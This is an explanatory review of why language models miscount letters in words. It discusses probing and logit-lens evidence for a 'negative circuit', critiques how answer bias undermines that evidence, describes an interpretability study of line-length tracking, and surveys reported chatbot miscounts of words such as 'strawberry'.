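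The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter and tested it on new words. At the last token of the word, the probes predicted the letter's count with over 80% accuracy in most layers of every model. In Qwen2.5-3B, they were over 90% accurate on individual tokens in the early layers. Their accuracy fell below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues infer that the models encode the count but lose some of this information before answering and fail to use the rest.

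They then applied the logit lens to wrong answers and found that the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the right number widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute about 4 percentage points to the MLP in the second-to-last layer, 9 to attention in the final layer and 8 to the final MLP. In LLaMA3.2-3B, almost all of the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the final MLP. They call these components a negative circuit and conclude that models often compute the right count internally and then suppress it.

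Activation patching between prompts with different words or letters gave weaker results. No attention layer restored much of the preference for the donor prompt's correct answer, and the effects were under 5% and scattered across many layers. One attention head in Qwen's final layer reduced the preference by 10 to 15%, which the researchers interpret as further evidence of suppression.

### Does the probe read letters or tokens?

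Datta and colleagues argue that they don't need a control task, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels, because a probe can't succeed on their data by memorising a count for each word. They are right that memorising wouldn't work, since no word appears in both the training and test data.

The same token can appear in both sets, though, because the data for these probes is split by word rather than by token. Suppose "kindness" is a training word, "darkness" is a test word, and both end in the token "ness". A probe may learn that this token adds two s's. Since counts add up across tokens, a linear probe that had learned the letter count for each common token could count the letters in words it had never seen. The hidden state would then need to identify only the tokens, and the probe would supply their letter counts, which the model itself may lack.

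The probes on individual tokens avoid this problem because they were tested on new tokens. They are the best evidence here that the models represent letters. But a short token usually contains a given letter once or not at all, so the 90% accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often guessing the most common count would be right. For whole words, a useful comparison would be a probe that receives only the word's length and its last token, since longer words tend to contain more of any letter.

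### What a habit of answering "1" does to the evidence

Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers, whatever the word. Either pattern gives an accuracy of about a third on balanced prompts. Datta and colleagues report both patterns but don't work out what they imply for the other measurements.

The count is reportedly just as readable when the model answers incorrectly as when it answers correctly. If a model always answers "1", it is right only for words in which the letter occurs once. Comparing its right and wrong answers then means comparing words with different counts, and it could have given every right answer without counting successfully.

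The evidence for suppression has a similar weakness. Suppose a final layer raises the probability of "1" on every prompt and does nothing else:

| Answer | Probability before the final layer | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "2" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "3" | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the right answer is 2, the layer widens the gap in probability between the model's answer and the right one from 0 to 0.3, without changing the probability of "2". When the right answer is 1, the layer raises the probability of "1" by 0.3. Averaged over balanced prompts, it raises the probability of the right answer by 0.1. The layer looks harmful only because the researchers measured the gap on prompts the model answered wrongly.

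Selecting only runs that end in a wrong answer could also produce the smaller effect in Llama. If three numbers are nearly tied before the final layer, a small change there determines which one the model outputs. The selected runs will therefore include many in which the final layer happened to put a wrong number ahead.

A better test would use prompts that a model answers with "1" when the right count is 2 or 3. If the late layers suppress a count that the model has computed, they should lower whichever of "2" and "3" is correct relative to the other. If they only favour "1", their effect on the balance between "2" and "3" should not depend on the word.

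The patching results can't settle this, because the researchers used only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer to the donor prompt. For a model that nearly always outputs "1", those donor prompts would mostly be ones whose right answer is 1. On those prompts, a head that lowers confidence in whichever answer is leading would have the same negative effect as one that suppresses correct counts.

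The experiments still support a modest use failure, since probes can partly read the count where the model produces its answer, but the answer hardly depends on that count. They don't show that a model had settled on the right count before its last layers overrode it, or that larger models have the same problem. GPT-4o scored 89.5% in Uzan and Pinter's tests without writing out any reasoning, although those questions were not balanced in the same way and a preference for "1" may have helped.

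### Counting the characters in a line

Models can learn to add up a property of their tokens when doing so helps them predict their training data. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To determine whether the next word fits, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains, though it receives only tokens.

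The token embeddings reflect each token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers use this to estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Roughly, each head multiplies the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Other heads compare the estimated count with the width of earlier lines, and later layers compare the space left with the length of the next word. When the researchers replaced the part of the hidden state that represents the count with the values for a different count, the model changed its prediction about the line break.

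Some of the attention heads find the start of a line by attending to the previous line break. In records of code changes, they also attend to the string "@@", which can mark another place to start counting from. Gurnee and colleagues used this knowledge to construct an illusion by inserting "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted a line break to which it had previously assigned a probability of 0.79.

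They also tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly pieces of code or separators, such as ">>" and "||". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. A further check would be to block the heads' attention to "@@" and see whether the model predicts the line break again.

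Like the error caused by the sharp-edged spotlight on the pavement, this one came from a normally reliable cue. Whether it is an encoding failure again depends on where we draw the boundary between encoding and use. The token embeddings still contain the correct lengths, so the error is a use failure if we draw the boundary there. The estimate of the line's length may be wrong by the end of the second layer, and if we draw the boundary at that point, a wrong estimate is an encoding failure.

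The line-breaking mechanism performs the kind of addition that Boman's table would require, so neither tokens nor the transformer design rules it out. Differences in training may explain why models do this addition for line length but not for r's. Text with fixed line widths is common in training data, and every line trains the model to track length, whereas few documents depend on the number of r's in a word. Line breaking also tolerates larger errors. Probes on the early layers read line length with a typical error of about five characters, which would be far too large for counting r's.

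### When a model spells the word out

Reasoning in writing improves models' letter counts much more than separating the letters in the prompt. In Xu and Ma's tests, GPT-4o counted letters correctly for 82.4% of words when it answered in its own way, and for nearly all of them when it reasoned step by step. The other models also improved greatly. Coding models that miscounted in ordinary conversation wrote Python programs that counted perfectly. Separating the letters alone brought no such gain, so the models probably needed help with counting as well as spelling.

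Fine-tuning raised Llama 3's accuracy from 34.6% to 70.4%, but this result is harder to interpret because the training answers included written reasoning. The model may have learned to spell words out rather than to count their letters silently. The improvement didn't carry over to counting the distinct letters in a word, where accuracy fell from 57.8% to 35.0%.

Some models released in 2026 still make these mistakes when they answer directly. In April, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple…* reports that users then asked about "cranberry", which also has three r's. When TechRadar's reporter tried both words with GPT-5.5, it correctly found three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry". The article suggests that OpenAI had fixed particular cases. The model could equally have learned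 the answer for "strawberry" from the many web pages that discuss it. In either case, the right answer would not be evidence that the model had counted the letters.

A misspelling can help separate recall from counting. In the forum thread *How many rs in strawberrry*, a user asked several Gemini 2.0 models to count the r's in the word spelled with an extra r, and the models answered three instead of four. They may have recalled the answer for the usual spelling, or treated the extra letter as a typing error.

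Other failures occur after the model has correctly spelled out the word, or in the spelling itself. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a conversation in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly, letter by letter, but still insisted that it had three e's instead of four. An OpenAI employee said that voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, rather than GPT-6. Missing knowledge of the spelling can't explain this error, but the model had already answered "three" before it spelled the word, and that answer remained in its input. LiFO reports that Google's search tool spelled "journalism" as "j-o-u-r-n-a-d-i-s-m", so even an accurate count of the letters in that spelling would have given the wrong number of l's.

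In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, five of six recent models correctly chose three as the number of r's in "strawberry", while GPT-5.2 reached three in its reasoning but then voted for another number. Single conversations can't establish error rates, but these show that a miscount can arise when a model recalls the spelling, tallies the letters or chooses the final answer.

Boman suggests a way to tell such causes apart by comparing a model's direct answer with its answers after four kinds of text: its own reasoning, a correct spelling, a spelling with one small error, and unrelated text of the same length. If the unrelated text helps as much as the correct spelling, the gain comes from extra computation and not from seeing the letters. The spelling with an error tests whether the model uses the spelling it is given. After reading "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-y", a model that counts the written r's should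 answer two, and one that recalls the answer for "strawberry" should answer three.
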